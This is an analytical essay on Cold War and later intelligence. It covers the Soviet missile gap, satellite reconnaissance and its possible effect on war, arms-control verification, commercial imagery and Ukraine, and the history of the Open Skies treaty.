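The U-2 took sharp pictures of whatever it flew over, but it flew rarely because Eisenhower feared that a lost aircraft could start a war. Day explains in *Of myths and missiles* that the flights could not end the argument because Air Force analysts could always say the missiles were in territory that remained unseen. In the spring of 1960, a joint group of analysts reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam and rated four others as possible.

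Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, had a stronger argument against a large Soviet missile programme than the lack of missiles in photographs. Judging by what American contractors needed to deploy missiles, he estimated that such a programme would employ up to 500,000 construction workers and leave traces everywhere. He found none. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was failing to detect them. Kaplan described Air Force briefers who, even years later, would show a picture of a medieval tower in Siberia and suggest that it might conceal an ICBM.

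On 1 May 1960 a U-2 set out to photograph suspected missile complexes at Plesetsk and Yurya, among other targets. Soviet forces shot it down, and Eisenhower ended flights over the Soviet Union. Parkinson and Potter think the photographs would have shown launch facilities at both places, which might have changed the estimates more than a year earlier.

Corona, the first American photographic satellite, returned its first usable film of the Soviet Union in August 1960. Its pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground. The August film contained no direct evidence of deployed ICBMs. A December mission photographed Plesetsk, and by the summer of 1961 analysts using improved film had identified two ICBM complexes. Satellite photographs could show what the Soviets had built and, with enough coverage, make a large hidden force implausible, but they could not show why there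 were so few launchers or how many Moscow meant to build.

Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, met British and American officers in London in April 1961, and the CIA circulated a report from him on 16 May. He called the missile gap a hoax and said Khrushchev had almost nothing but wanted to look as though he had a great missile force. Penkovsky also warned that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles, because the whole economy was working towards it.

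Penkovsky's report was correct, but at first it changed very little. Absher (2009), a former CIA analyst, recounts in *Mind-Sets and Missiles* that Edward Proctor, who led the agency's missile task force, wrote on 2 June that the Soviets probably had 25 or fewer ICBMs on launchers and that the forthcoming estimate should be withdrawn. But Penkovsky's information came from a Soviet marshal, whom the CIA would not name for fear of exposing Penkovsky. Other agencies treated the marshal's word as unsubstantiated, and the June estimate still put the number at 50 to 100, with Penkovsky's report in a footnote. Howard Stoertz, who was in charge of the estimate, later said that he knew what he had with a U-2 photograph, but could never meet this source or find out who he was.

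Absher attributes the doubts about Penkovsky's account to a bias towards technical sources and to money, since the Air Force's budget depended on the high estimates. That may be a little unfair to the sceptics, because a single agent can lie or be misled, and Moscow had been deceiving foreigners about its missiles for years. The agencies finally lowered their estimate because Penkovsky's account agreed with that summer's satellite film. On 21 September 1961 they put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers, which was still too high, but a force of that size could not have disarmed the United States.

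### Did the American build-up slow down?

Eisenhower doubted the missile gap and resisted some of the spending it inspired, but *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, counts about a dozen nuclear weapons programmes that his government started or sped up after Sputnik. He could not publish his best evidence without admitting to the U-2 flights, which he thought would shock Americans because they broke international law. In January 1960 his defence secretary said that there was no missile gap. A week later, senators asked Allen Dulles, the CIA director, why the agency had changed the basis of its estimates.

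Even complete openness might not have won Eisenhower the argument in 1960, because Kennedy could have known everything the CIA knew and still have worried. Dulles, the CIA director, briefed Kennedy on Soviet missiles that July, when Kennedy was already the Democratic candidate for president. Day uses the letter describing this meeting to refute the story that Kennedy knew nothing until he took office. But in an estimate published nine days after the briefing, Dulles's best guess was still that the Soviets would have 400 launchers by mid-1963.

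As president, Kennedy could not claim for long that America was behind in missiles. Roswell Gilpatric, his deputy secretary of defence, later told WGBH, a public broadcaster in Boston, that officials had concluded by February or March 1961 that America was ahead. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, embarrassed the White House when he let this slip to reporters.

The administration then decided to build 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. Kaplan told the JFK Library panel that the Strategic Air Command had wanted 10,000, the Joint Chiefs 2,000 and the White House 600. When Kennedy asked why the number was 1,000, McNamara replied that he could not get the chiefs any lower. Gilpatric recalled the dispute similarly in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986), saying that the Air Force first wanted several thousand,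 came down to 2,000 and found 1,000 very hard to accept. Naftali described a strategic argument as well, that the Soviets might begin a crash programme at any time and be ahead in four years.

Correcting the estimates probably helped McNamara resist the larger requests, since a confirmed Soviet lead would have made them hard to refuse. But the United States still planned a far larger force than the Soviets had. The thousand Minutemen were about eleven times the number of Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1963, and the United States also had bombers and missile submarines. Kaplan added that the Air Force eventually got its 2,000 as warheads, when engineers fitted 550 of the missiles with three each.

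Better intelligence also shifted American worries to other threats. Naftali said that once officials stopped expecting a Soviet first strike, they began to see subversion in poorer countries as the main danger, and early in 1962 they set up a special group on counterinsurgency. Their worries had shifted in a similar way earlier, from bombers to missiles. In both cases, officials revised their estimates of Soviet weapons much faster than their belief that the Soviets were on the offensive.

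### Telling Khrushchev that his bluff had failed

In June 1961 Khrushchev met Kennedy in Vienna and threatened to sign a treaty giving Communist East Germany control over access to West Berlin, where American, British and French troops were stationed. His threats depended partly on the belief that the United States was behind in missiles, or at least could not be sure it was ahead. On 21 October Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric publicly refuted this belief in a speech to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia.

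Time's *Nation Our Real Strength* printed long excerpts from the speech, in which Gilpatric listed 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons. He said the United States could hit back after a Soviet surprise attack at least as hard as the Soviets could strike first. He did not mention satellites, but Real Time 1960s' *Kennedy spokesman anyone who attacks U.S. will be destroyed* quotes him as saying that the "Iron Curtain is not so impenetrable" that Americans had to believe Moscow's boasts. Kennedy had read the speech in advance, and the secretary of state had made changes to it. Gilpatric said in 1986 that it was meant to convince the Soviets that the United States was ready for any threat to Berlin, and to persuade America's European allies to build up their conventional forces.

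Khrushchev dropped his deadline for the treaty in an address on 17 October, before the speech that Absher suggests made him do it. UC San Diego's *Cuban Crisis*, a set of teaching notes, attributes his decision to a promise of negotiations. When the negotiations stalled, Khrushchev blamed American military superiority for Washington's refusal to give way.

Naftali argues that the speech pushed Khrushchev towards a more dangerous course. His whole security policy in 1961 had assumed that the Americans would not discover how little he had. According to Naftali, records of the Presidium, the Soviet leadership's inner council, show that Khrushchev told colleagues afterwards the Americans would now play the Soviets' own game of frightening the other side into concessions. He chose to press the United States all over the world rather than keep quiet until his missiles were ready, and Naftali believes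 this led to the Cuban crisis.

### Why put missiles in Cuba?

Khrushchev decided in the spring of 1962 to send medium- and intermediate-range missiles to Cuba in secret. He planned to reveal them after the American elections in November. In his memoirs he said he wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, even up the balance of power, and preserve Soviet prestige in Latin America.

The plan supports the second of these. It called for 40 launchers, which Absher says would have doubled the number of Soviet missiles able to reach the American mainland. The Soviets could not have added that many ICBMs at home nearly as quickly. Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, at first would not say whether he agreed. He later agreed to the plan as a way to strengthen the socialist countries' position in the world, not as a desperate attempt to avert an attack on Cuba.

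Khrushchev had reason to fear for Cuba. CIA-trained exiles had invaded at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, and that November Kennedy ordered another secret effort to overthrow Castro. In March 1962 Khrushchev's son-in-law, Alexei Adzhubei, reported that Kennedy had compared Cuba with Hungary, where Soviet troops had crushed a revolution in 1956 (*Alexei Adzhubei's Account of His Visit to Washington*, 1962). Soviet leaders could easily have taken that as a threat. During the crisis, Khrushchev proposed dismantling the missiles if Kennedy pledged not to invade, according to the Wilson Center's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962).

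The proposal is weaker evidence than it seems, because a leader who wanted a dignified way out would have asked for the same pledge whatever his original motive. The plan also included some 50,000 troops and 80 short-range nuclear cruise missiles to defend the coast, which might have been enough if the aim was only to deter an invasion. The size of the force therefore suggests that defending Cuba was not Khrushchev's only purpose. It does not rule that purpose out, because he could have argued that nothing would deter Washington like a threat to its own cities.

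Berlin may have been another reason for Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba. In WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Gilpatric said he had not considered the missiles a major strategic move, but thought they would greatly complicate American policy in Berlin and NATO. According to Prologue Magazine, McNamara thought they did not change the strategic balance at all, while the Joint Chiefs disagreed. Khrushchev's decision depended on what he expected to gain, and he had just seen how much political use he could get from missiles that did not exist.

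Khrushchev's low opinion of Kennedy better explains why he thought the plan to put missiles in Cuba would work than why he wanted it. In Time's *Breaking with Moscow*, the former Soviet diplomat Arkady Shevchenko recalls a colleague telling him that Khrushchev came away from Vienna thinking Kennedy a mere "boy" who would give in to pressure. Khrushchev went ahead even though the Soviet foreign minister warned him in May 1962 that missiles in Cuba would cause a political explosion in the United States.

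The Soviet evidence therefore supports a strategic motive alongside a real concern for Cuba. It is less clear that Gilpatric's speech tipped the decision. Naftali's account of the Presidium records concerns a general policy of pressure, and its link to Cuba is his inference, though a reasonable one. Khrushchev was also angry about American missiles in Turkey and Italy, and he would have been behind in ICBMs even without the speech. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* holds that the myth of the missile gap contributed to the deployment of those American missiles, so the original error deserves some of the blame for the crisis, along with its correction.

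### Relief in Washington, exposure in Moscow

The new intelligence eased American leaders' fears of a surprise attack. It also let them be firmer, as the bargaining theory would predict when a government learns that its rival is weaker than it feared. Naftali thinks the falling estimates helped Kennedy stand his ground over Berlin in the summer of 1961.

Khrushchev learned nothing comparably reassuring. He already knew that he was behind. Now he learned that the Americans knew it too, while they were building more missiles and could increasingly see where his were. Naftali says Soviet records show that the leaders were not seeking the ability to strike first and feared an American attack. Secrecy had protected them by making a weak force look strong. Neither the satellite film nor Gilpatric's speech gave them reason to think they no longer needed protection, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Learning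 from the Missile Crisis* notes that Kennedy's team was also hinting that it might use nuclear weapons first.

Kennedy could have told Khrushchev privately that the bluff had failed. His brother Robert was meeting a Soviet intelligence officer who carried messages to Moscow, yet Naftali found no sign that anyone in the administration proposed using this channel. A private message would have spared Khrushchev a public humiliation during a party congress. The historian John Prados told the same panel that such a message, joined to an offer on arms control, might have led to progress. Naftali was doubtful, because Kennedy had already secretly offered better terms for a nuclear test ban before Vienna, and Khrushchev had turned them down to press his demands over Berlin. A private message also would not have reassured the European allies, who had heard the same Soviet threats and were half the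 reason for the speech.

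## Did reconnaissance satellites make war less likely?

Satellites exposed Khrushchev's weakness in 1961, which did little to calm him. By the mid-1960s, however, the superpowers were photographing each other from orbit, and each knew about the other's satellites but did not shoot them down. Historians and political scientists have often credited this arrangement with helping to prevent a direct war between the two. Researchers have also tested this claim statistically, which they haven't done for most claims about intelligence and peace.

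### Spying that survives discovery

Most espionage stops working once the target discovers it. A government can arrest a foreign agent or fix the flaw that let an intruder into its computers. It can do much less about a satellite, because it cannot easily hide an army from the camera, and interfering with the satellite could start a war.

The political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke, writing for the Lowy Institute, argue that satellites can deter as well as inform. A government with satellites expects to see an invasion force assembling. A would-be attacker knows this, so it cannot count on surprise and may look for another option. The defender is less afraid of a surprise attack and so has less reason to strike first.

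The argument fits the earlier example of a first-strike advantage, in which A and B dispute a prize worth 100 and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does, so no division satisfies both. If satellites remove most of the advantage of surprise and those probabilities become 0.65 and 0.55, A will accept as little as 55 and B will concede up to 65, so a deal is possible.

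The same pictures can help an attacker choose targets. Early and Gartzke reply that everyone knows about this advantage and nobody can easily undo it, so the weaker side will usually make concessions instead of fighting. That is plausible if the advantage is the same whoever moves first. Suppose good pictures raise A's chance of winning any war from 0.6 to 0.75. The settlements that both sides prefer to war then shift from those giving A 50–70 to those giving A 65–85. B is worse off, but the two sides can still settle peacefully.

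The claim that reconnaissance satellites made war less likely is less plausible if their pictures mainly help whoever strikes first, for instance by showing where the other side's bombers are currently parked. In September 1961, when satellite film was revealing how few missiles the Soviets had, the White House aide Carl Kaysen outlined a small surprise attack meant to destroy Soviet long-range forces on the ground. The plan, which Kennedy never adopted, depended on knowing how few targets there were.

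*Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) traces how the American and Soviet governments gradually came to tolerate each other's reconnaissance satellites. Sputnik crossed the United States several times in 1957 without permission, which made it hard for Moscow to claim afterwards that a country's airspace extended into orbit. Moscow still protested against American reconnaissance satellites until 1963, by which time it had its own, called Zenit. From 1962 both governments also reported their launches to a United Nations register, without having to say what each satellite was for. Each could therefore know that the other was watching without either facing the embarrassment of admitting it in public.

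The United States was especially cautious about revealing its satellites. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy ordered strict secrecy because he feared that the Soviets, who had already shot down a U-2, might interfere with the satellites if the United States boasted about them. President Carter first publicly acknowledged American satellite reconnaissance on 1 October 1978. Until then, for about eighteen years, any deterrent effect depended on what governments knew privately about each other.

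There is little direct evidence that being watched restrained a government. Muszyński-Sulima cites a 1964 American intelligence estimate that Moscow had ruled out matching the American arsenal because it recognised that "the US would detect and match or overmatch such an effort". The estimate was a guess about Soviet reasoning, and it turned out to be wrong. The Soviet Union went from about 200 ICBM launchers at the time to more than 1,500 by the early 1970s, even though American satellites could photograph them.

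There is somewhat better evidence that satellites reassured governments. In September 1962 the United States launched a satellite to photograph Cuba, but it photographed only clouds. But during the missile crisis that followed, satellite film of Eastern Europe showed that the Soviet Union's allies were making only minor military preparations. Kennedy's advisers correctly concluded that Moscow was not preparing for a major war. If they had feared that it was, they would have had more reason to consider striking first.

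### Sixty years of serious disputes

*Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke 2021) used new data on which countries had reconnaissance satellites to test whether the satellites made high-casualty militarized interstate disputes less likely from 1950 to 2010. A pair of states was significantly less likely to enter such a dispute if either the potential attacker or the potential target had satellites, and the effect was especially strong if both did. The result held when the analysis accounted for other explanations, such as the two states' power, the distance between them, their alliances and any continuing rivalry.

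Counting only disputes with many casualties leaves out verbal threats and other minor incidents, so the test comes closer to measuring war. But such disputes are rare, so a few of them can strongly influence the result.

The measure also leaves out anything a state gains without heavy fighting. Early and Gartzke expect the disadvantaged side to concede, and a state that gives up territory under threat looks as peaceful in these data as one that was never threatened. Some aggressors may also have switched to methods that are hard to expose with satellites. Early and Gartzke cite Russia's use of soldiers without insignia in Crimea in 2014, a few years after their data end. If visibility pushes governments towards coercion and disguise, serious disputes can become rarer without states becoming safer.

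The deterrence argument most directly explains why satellites would protect the country that owns them. It explains less well why an attacker's satellites would make an attack less likely, since the attacker knows its own plans and can use the pictures to carry them out. To explain that, Early and Gartzke need the other half of their theory, in which an obvious advantage leads to concessions. The effect is stronger in pairs where both countries own satellites, which fits either half.

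Another dataset combines United Nations records of satellites from 1957 to 2017 with a database kept by the Union of Concerned Scientists, and covers international crises instead of disputes. In these data, the association between satellites and the start and length of crises depends heavily on how powerful the states are and how far apart they are. The data show no sign that satellites affect how much violence states use once a crisis has begun.

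These results are compatible with Early and Gartzke's, because satellites might prevent some confrontations without affecting the ones that still happen. But if constant observation helped governments avoid miscalculating during a crisis, one would expect their crises to be less violent, and apparently they are not. If satellites do reduce conflict, they would therefore have to do so earlier, when a government is deciding whether to start a confrontation.

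### Would satellite owners have stayed at peace anyway?

Countries do not acquire satellites at random, and for most of the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union were almost alone in flying them. Wilson (2021) cites a US Air Force report that counted 38 countries with surveillance or remote-sensing satellites by 2018. The number of such satellites outside the United States had roughly tripled in a decade, from nearly 100. Much of the spread therefore came at the very end of the period Early and Gartzke studied or after it, and their evidence from earlier decades depends on a few rich and powerful states.

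Early and Gartzke's controls for power, distance, alliances and rivalry address some of the obvious problems. Powerful states have more quarrels than weak ones and can fight further from home, so a comparison that ignored power and distance would probably make satellites seem to cause more conflict than they do. Alliances matter because allies seldom fight each other, whether or not they have satellites. Rivalry may matter most, since countries in long-running conflicts are more likely to acquire satellites. That tendency alone would make satellites look dangerous, so the opposite finding strengthens Early and Gartzke's case.

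The effect of nuclear weapons is harder to separate from that of satellites. A statistical control can separate the two only if enough countries have had one without the other. Japan and Germany have no nuclear weapons, but they launched their first spy satellites in 2003 and 2006, which provides only a few years of evidence before 2010. Britain had nuclear weapons and relied largely on American satellite pictures. The American and Soviet case is also difficult, because both countries had nuclear weapons from 1949 and had avoided open war with each other for more than a decade before either had a working reconnaissance satellite.

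Statistical controls cannot remove everything else that changed for the same few countries at about the same time. In the 1960s both superpowers put missiles in submarines and hardened silos, so neither could hope to disarm the other. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both, and they set up a hotline in 1963 and gradually accepted the division of Germany. Two wary states with a great deal to lose might have launched satellites and avoided war for the same reasons. This problem is worst for the finding about pairs of states that both own satellites, because those pairs are the fewest and the least like other pairs.

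Satellite ownership is also an imperfect measure of which governments have satellite images, because governments share them. An American ally without satellites may learn of an approaching attack sooner than a country with one mediocre satellite of its own. Errors like these would usually make a real effect look smaller, so they are no reason to dismiss the finding. But sharing makes it harder to tell whether the images or the American alliance protects such an ally, since the two tend to come together.

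The slow delivery of early satellite photographs raises a further doubt. Until the end of 1976, American photographic satellites returned their film to earth in capsules, and analysts might not see a picture until days or weeks after the satellite took it. In August 1968 an American satellite photographed Soviet preparations to invade Czechoslovakia, but the film reached Washington after the invasion. From 1970, satellites that detected the heat of rockets gave much quicker warning, but only of missiles. For roughly the first third of the satellite era that Early and Gartzke studied, photographs were therefore useful for finding new missile bases but unreliable for detecting an army about to move.

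If satellites keep the peace by warning of surprise attacks, their effect should be clearly stronger after the United States began receiving pictures electronically. Evidence of that increase would support the theory more than adding another control variable would. So would documents showing that a government shelved an attack because satellites would have revealed it. Without such evidence, Early and Gartzke's result is a good reason to doubt that satellites have made war more likely overall, but weaker evidence that they have prevented wars.

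### How satellites made arms control checkable

The connection between satellites and arms control is easier to establish. Neither superpower wanted foreign inspectors on its military bases, and neither would limit its own missiles unless it could check that the other was complying. Satellites let them check from outside. In 1972 they signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, which restricted defences against missiles, and the *Interim Agreement*, a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles. As the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) notes, satellites verified the freeze in place of inspectors on the ground.

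In both documents, each side promised to check compliance by "national technical means of verification", with no mention of satellites. Richard Helms, then director of the CIA, told an audience at the National War College that the phrase meant satellite reconnaissance, and that both governments understood this and would avoid a lot of trouble by not saying so explicitly.

The two sides also promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means and not to use deliberate concealment that would impede them. The ban on concealment did not require them to change how they already built and repaired things, so a shipyard that had always worked under a roof could continue to. They set up a Standing Consultative Commission to discuss anything ambiguous, including unintended interference with each other's satellites. The treaty protected spying that Khrushchev's government had called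 illegal ten years earlier, at least when the spying was for verification.

Satellite photography was well suited to checking the limits in the *Interim Agreement* because they covered missile launchers and submarines, which are large and take months or years to build. Neither side could start building new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972 or enlarge its existing silos by more than 10 to 15 per cent. The United States could have up to 710 missile launchers on submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950. The American delegation said it attached special importance to the rule against concealment in areas used for fitting out and berthing submarines, where a new roof could have hidden the boats.

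The two sides agreed on much less where satellites could not see well. The United States wanted to ban ICBMs on mobile launchers, which can move between photographs, but it dropped the proposal to get a deal and declared on its own that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The freeze did not limit warheads either, and a picture of a closed silo cannot show whether the missile inside carries one warhead or three.

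In SALT II, the follow-on treaty that Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1979, the two governments agreed to alter some of their own weapons so that the other side could identify them more easily from above. According to Muszyński-Sulima, the treaty required visible differences between some aircraft and missiles. If two versions of a bomber did different jobs, for example, the version under the stricter limit had to look different in a way connected with its job.

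Verification helps with one part of the commitment problem. State A may fear that state B will build missiles in secret and reveal them only when they are ready. Satellites let A find out early enough to respond, so B has less to gain by cheating and A can accept limits that would otherwise be too risky. But satellites cannot stop a government from openly withdrawing from an agreement. The 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed either side to withdraw on six months' notice, and the United States gave notice in December 2001 and left six months later.

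Helms thought mutual observation from space was crucial to making a major arms control treaty possible. Given Soviet hostility to inspectors, it is hard to see what could have replaced satellites. It is less certain how much the treaties reduced the risk of war. Both sides kept adding warheads through the 1970s, and relations were very bad again by 1983. But the treaties made each side's future launcher numbers easier to predict, which might have prevented another missile gap.

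### Pictures for sale

Governments lost their monopoly on satellite imagery in stages. In April 1986, news organisations broadcast pictures of the Chernobyl nuclear power station from an American civilian satellite and a French commercial one while Moscow was playing down the explosion there. High-quality commercial imagery was widely available from about 2000. In 2021, outside researchers used it to discover large fields of new missile silos in China. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* contrasts this with 1962, when Kennedy's control over aerial photographs of Cuba let him keep the first days of the missile crisis secret during an election campaign.

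In principle, commercial imagery extends the protection that Early and Gartzke describe to countries that could never afford a satellite. They report in an article for Good Authority that a limited test supports this, though only about ten years of their data overlap with widespread access to such imagery. Commercial imagery may also make a government's warnings, such as that a neighbour is massing troops, easier to believe. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021) point out in *Private Eyes in the Sky* that outsiders with their own pictures can check what a government says.

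Countries can also buy satellite images for aggressive purposes. Iraq was buying them from France around the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990. France stopped selling them to Iraq after the invasion, which left the American-led coalition with a near monopoly on images of the battlefield. The coalition then moved two army corps far to the west across the Saudi desert, and Iraq did not react in time. A country that buys its images from others may therefore lose access to them in a crisis, when it needs them most, and its enemy can still surprise it.

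Whitman Cobb describes several ways commercial space companies might restrain war, including by informing the public, and calls the case for them compelling but still uncertain. Russia's invasion of Ukraine was soon a hard test of the idea that visibility restrains war.

### A forecast about Ukraine

In a Good Authority article in January 2022, about six weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, Early and Gartzke applied their theory to the Russian build-up. Satellites had made the build-up impossible to deny, so President Putin had denied only that it was preparation for an attack. They argued that Russia could no longer surprise Ukraine with a conventional invasion and would therefore need a very large force. The expense, the risk and the damage to Russia's reputation "could give Putin pause", they wrote.

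The article said that Putin seemed to be considering a massive invasion as a second-best strategy, and that Moscow might also use the threat of one to extract concessions. It warned that satellites are good at showing what a state is doing but poor at showing why, and that exposure does not always stop aggression. It is therefore unfair to call the article a failed forecast of peace, though its argument did lean towards restraint.

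Russia invaded on 24 February. Writing for 360info later that year, Early and Gartzke compared satellites to security cameras, which record crimes because some criminals go ahead anyway, and said that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails. Their reply is reasonable, because a single attack can't refute their earlier claim that satellites make serious attacks less frequent. But any invasion can be explained as an exception, and deterred attacks leave nothing to photograph. Support for the theory therefore has to come from the statistics, with all their problems, or from evidence of attacks that governments considered and gave up.

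Russia's invasion of Ukraine counts against the theory's account of deterrence. Losing surprise should discourage an attacker who needs surprise to win. Russian planners expected a ten-day campaign, so they cannot have believed they needed it very much. No satellite could have corrected their misjudgement of how well each side would fight. Good pictures of Ukrainian bases may even have encouraged them by showing an army that looked beatable.

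The visibility of the build-up was also useful to Putin. As Early and Gartzke acknowledge, Russia did not try to hide the possibility of an invasion and used it to press demands on NATO, until many observers suspected a bluff. An army assembled to frighten a neighbour looks much the same from orbit as one assembled to invade it, so satellites could reveal the build-up without ruling out that Russia was only making threats.

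Satellite images showed the Russian columns but did not reveal Russia's plan, so surprise was still possible. Early and Gartzke had suggested that watching Russian bases might reveal where an attack would come. A study of the war's first months by Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues found that Ukraine had expected the main attack in the east, and that Russian troops north of Kyiv at first outnumbered the defenders by twelve to one.

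Once the fighting began, satellites probably did hurt the attacker. The United States gave Ukraine timely imagery, which helped its small mobile units find and destroy Russian armour on the roads to Kyiv, and CSIS's *Extending the Battlespace to Space* describes extensive Ukrainian use of commercial space services. Satellite images also contradicted Russian denials about the killing of civilians in Bucha. Russia's losses might deter a government planning an invasion today, although the prospect of satellites helping Ukraine did not deter Russia.

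## What did Open Skies and other agreed inspections achieve?

A government can photograph a rival from orbit without permission, but it needs the rival's consent to fly a camera over its territory, walk through its missile factories or question its engineers. Agreed inspections can reach places that satellites cannot see into, and they can give both sides the same evidence, which neither can easily call a fake. The host still decides how much to show, and it can refuse inspections if it fears the inspectors.

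### Eisenhower's offer

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military bases and let each other's aircraft photograph them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017) says he expected greater transparency to make direct conflict less likely. Moscow refused, arguing that the flights would be a cover for extensive spying, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*.

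The Soviet leaders had reason to object, because the flights would have taught the Americans far more than the Soviets. Anyone could already buy good maps of the United States and read what its generals told Congress about their bombers, while foreigners could not travel freely in the Soviet Union. The flights would also have exposed Soviet weakness. American officials were starting to overestimate the Soviet bomber fleet that summer, and photographs of Soviet airfields could have corrected them. The refusal protected this secret for only a year, until the U-2 began flying over the Soviet Union without permission.

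### How the treaty worked

President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev was already opening up Soviet politics. Members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, began negotiating in February 1990 and signed the Treaty on Open Skies in March 1992. It took effect in January 2002, after Russia and Belarus ratified it.

According to NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies*, each state had to accept a fixed number of observation flights a year and could make no more than that number itself. Russia and Belarus shared a quota of 42, the United States also had 42, and mid-sized powers such as France and Ukraine had 12 each. No state could use more than half of another's quota. The observing state had to give at least 72 hours' notice, then submit a flight plan at least 24 hours before take-off. The plan could include any point in the host's territory, and the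 observing state had 96 hours from arrival to finish.

Officers from the observing and host countries could sit in the same aircraft, which two researchers quoted by The Moscow Times (2021) considered the Open Skies treaty's unique feature. The host received a copy of everything the sensors recorded, and any other member could buy one. The treaty allowed ordinary cameras, video, infrared scanners and radar, but limited how sharp their images could be. Photographs could show details no smaller than about 30 centimetres, which was enough to tell a tank from a truck but not to reveal much about the tank. The host had three days' notice of a flight, enough time to move a secret aircraft into a hangar but hardly enough to hide an armoured division.

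Open Skies members made about 100 flights a year. The Soviet Union had refused Eisenhower's offer, but Russia became the treaty's heaviest user. VOV World's *Russia officially withdraws from Open Skies Treaty* reports Russian foreign ministry figures of 1,580 flights by the time Russia left. Russia had made 646 of them and received 449, so it was the observer or the host in about 70 per cent of all flights.

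In May 1991, before the larger treaty was signed, Hungary and Romania agreed that each could fly over the other four times a year. Their relations were poor, mainly because of a dispute over the Hungarian minority in Transylvania, where ethnic clashes had killed several people the year before. Neither country had satellites, and the Warsaw Pact, to which both belonged, was falling apart. The agreement is good evidence that governments can accept inspection while their relations are poor, but weaker evidence that inspection improved those relations, because pictures of airfields could not settle how Romania should treat its Hungarian citizens. The two governments signed a treaty on such matters in 1996, when both wanted to join NATO and had to show that they could get along.

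### Were the pictures any use?

The United States learned little from Open Skies that it could not learn from its own satellites. In 2014 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended putting off an upgrade of the American observation aircraft because satellite images were so easy to get. Most of America's European allies had no reconnaissance satellites. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that the flights let them collect intelligence without depending on Washington. That advantage shrank as commercial satellites improved. By the mid-2010s companies were selling satellite images about as sharp as the photographs the treaty allowed from its flights.

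Unlike a spy satellite photograph, an Open Skies photograph was something a government could show to others without revealing a secret. The host country could not easily dispute it, because its own officers had been on the aircraft and it had its own copy of the data.

The war in Ukraine showed how little Open Skies flights could matter. In April 2014, a month after annexing Crimea, Russia cancelled an American flight, which American officials said was meant to limit spying on its forces near the Ukrainian border. Flights later resumed, but BITS (2018), a research centre in Berlin, notes that unarmed aircraft could not enter the war zones. No one flew over Crimea either, because Russia offered to include it only in flights over Russian territory, and the other members refused to imply that Crimea was Russian.

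In December 2018, after Russia attacked Ukrainian naval vessels in the Black Sea, the United States and five other Open Skies members made a special flight over eastern Ukraine at Kyiv's request. Washington said the flight was meant to show Russia the American commitment to Ukraine's defence. The aircraft probably did not go near the contested areas, so the flight was mainly a gesture of support. It obliged nobody to fight, so Moscow had little reason to be impressed by it.

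### How the treaty lost its two largest members

The United States complained mainly that Russia restricted flights along its border with Georgia and over Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. In 2017 the United States announced its own limits on Russian flights over Alaska and Hawaii. Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, also accused Russia of photographing American infrastructure to target it with precision weapons. The Russian Foreign Ministry replied that the Americans themselves had insisted on opening every member's entire territory, with the Soviet Union in mind, and had forgotten that the rule would apply to them too.

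The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020. Russia's parliament objected that Washington could still get pictures of Russia from its NATO allies, and Russia left on 18 December 2021. It invaded Ukraine less than ten weeks later. The treaty would probably have added little warning, because commercial satellites were already photographing the build-up.

The treaty is still in force. The Dutch government's treaty database lists 32 remaining members, including Ukraine and Belarus. A Belarusian diplomat, quoted on Belarus.by, said the departures of Russia and the United States had cut the area the treaty covers by 80 per cent. The true figure is closer to 60 per cent because Canada is still a member. No member can now fly over either country under the treaty. The Carnegie Endowment's *Is There a Future for Open Skies Without Russia?* (2021) predicted that the treaty would become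 only symbolic without Moscow. A Russian return looks unlikely. In December 2026 Russia's arms control envoy in Vienna questioned whether the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which hosts the treaty's commission, should have any part in future arms control, according to Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026).

This history suggests that openness mostly followed from good relations. Moscow refused in 1955, agreed once the Cold War was ending, and left when relations were at their worst in decades. When the German government asked parliament for ratification, its bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Vertrag vom 24. März 1992* (1993), described the treaty as an expression of a new, cooperative understanding of security.

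Friendship may not be the only route to arms control, though. Uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics can also make it possible, the political scientist Jane Vaynman argues in a 2026 book, as summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. That fits 1992, when nobody could be sure who would rule Russia in a few years. The treaty was also fairly durable, with flights continuing for years after Russia annexed Crimea.

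### From the Congress of Vienna to Cambodia

In *Promoting Peace with Information*, Lindley (2006) studies agreed transparency in a wider set of cases. Five are crises between 1814 and the 1830s that the great powers dealt with through a series of meetings called the Concert of Europe, and four are United Nations peacekeeping missions. He pairs hopeful hypotheses, such as the idea that transparency reduces unwarranted fears, with their opposites, and works out what the record should contain if each were true. He then traces events step by step to find out who learned what and whether it changed their behaviour.

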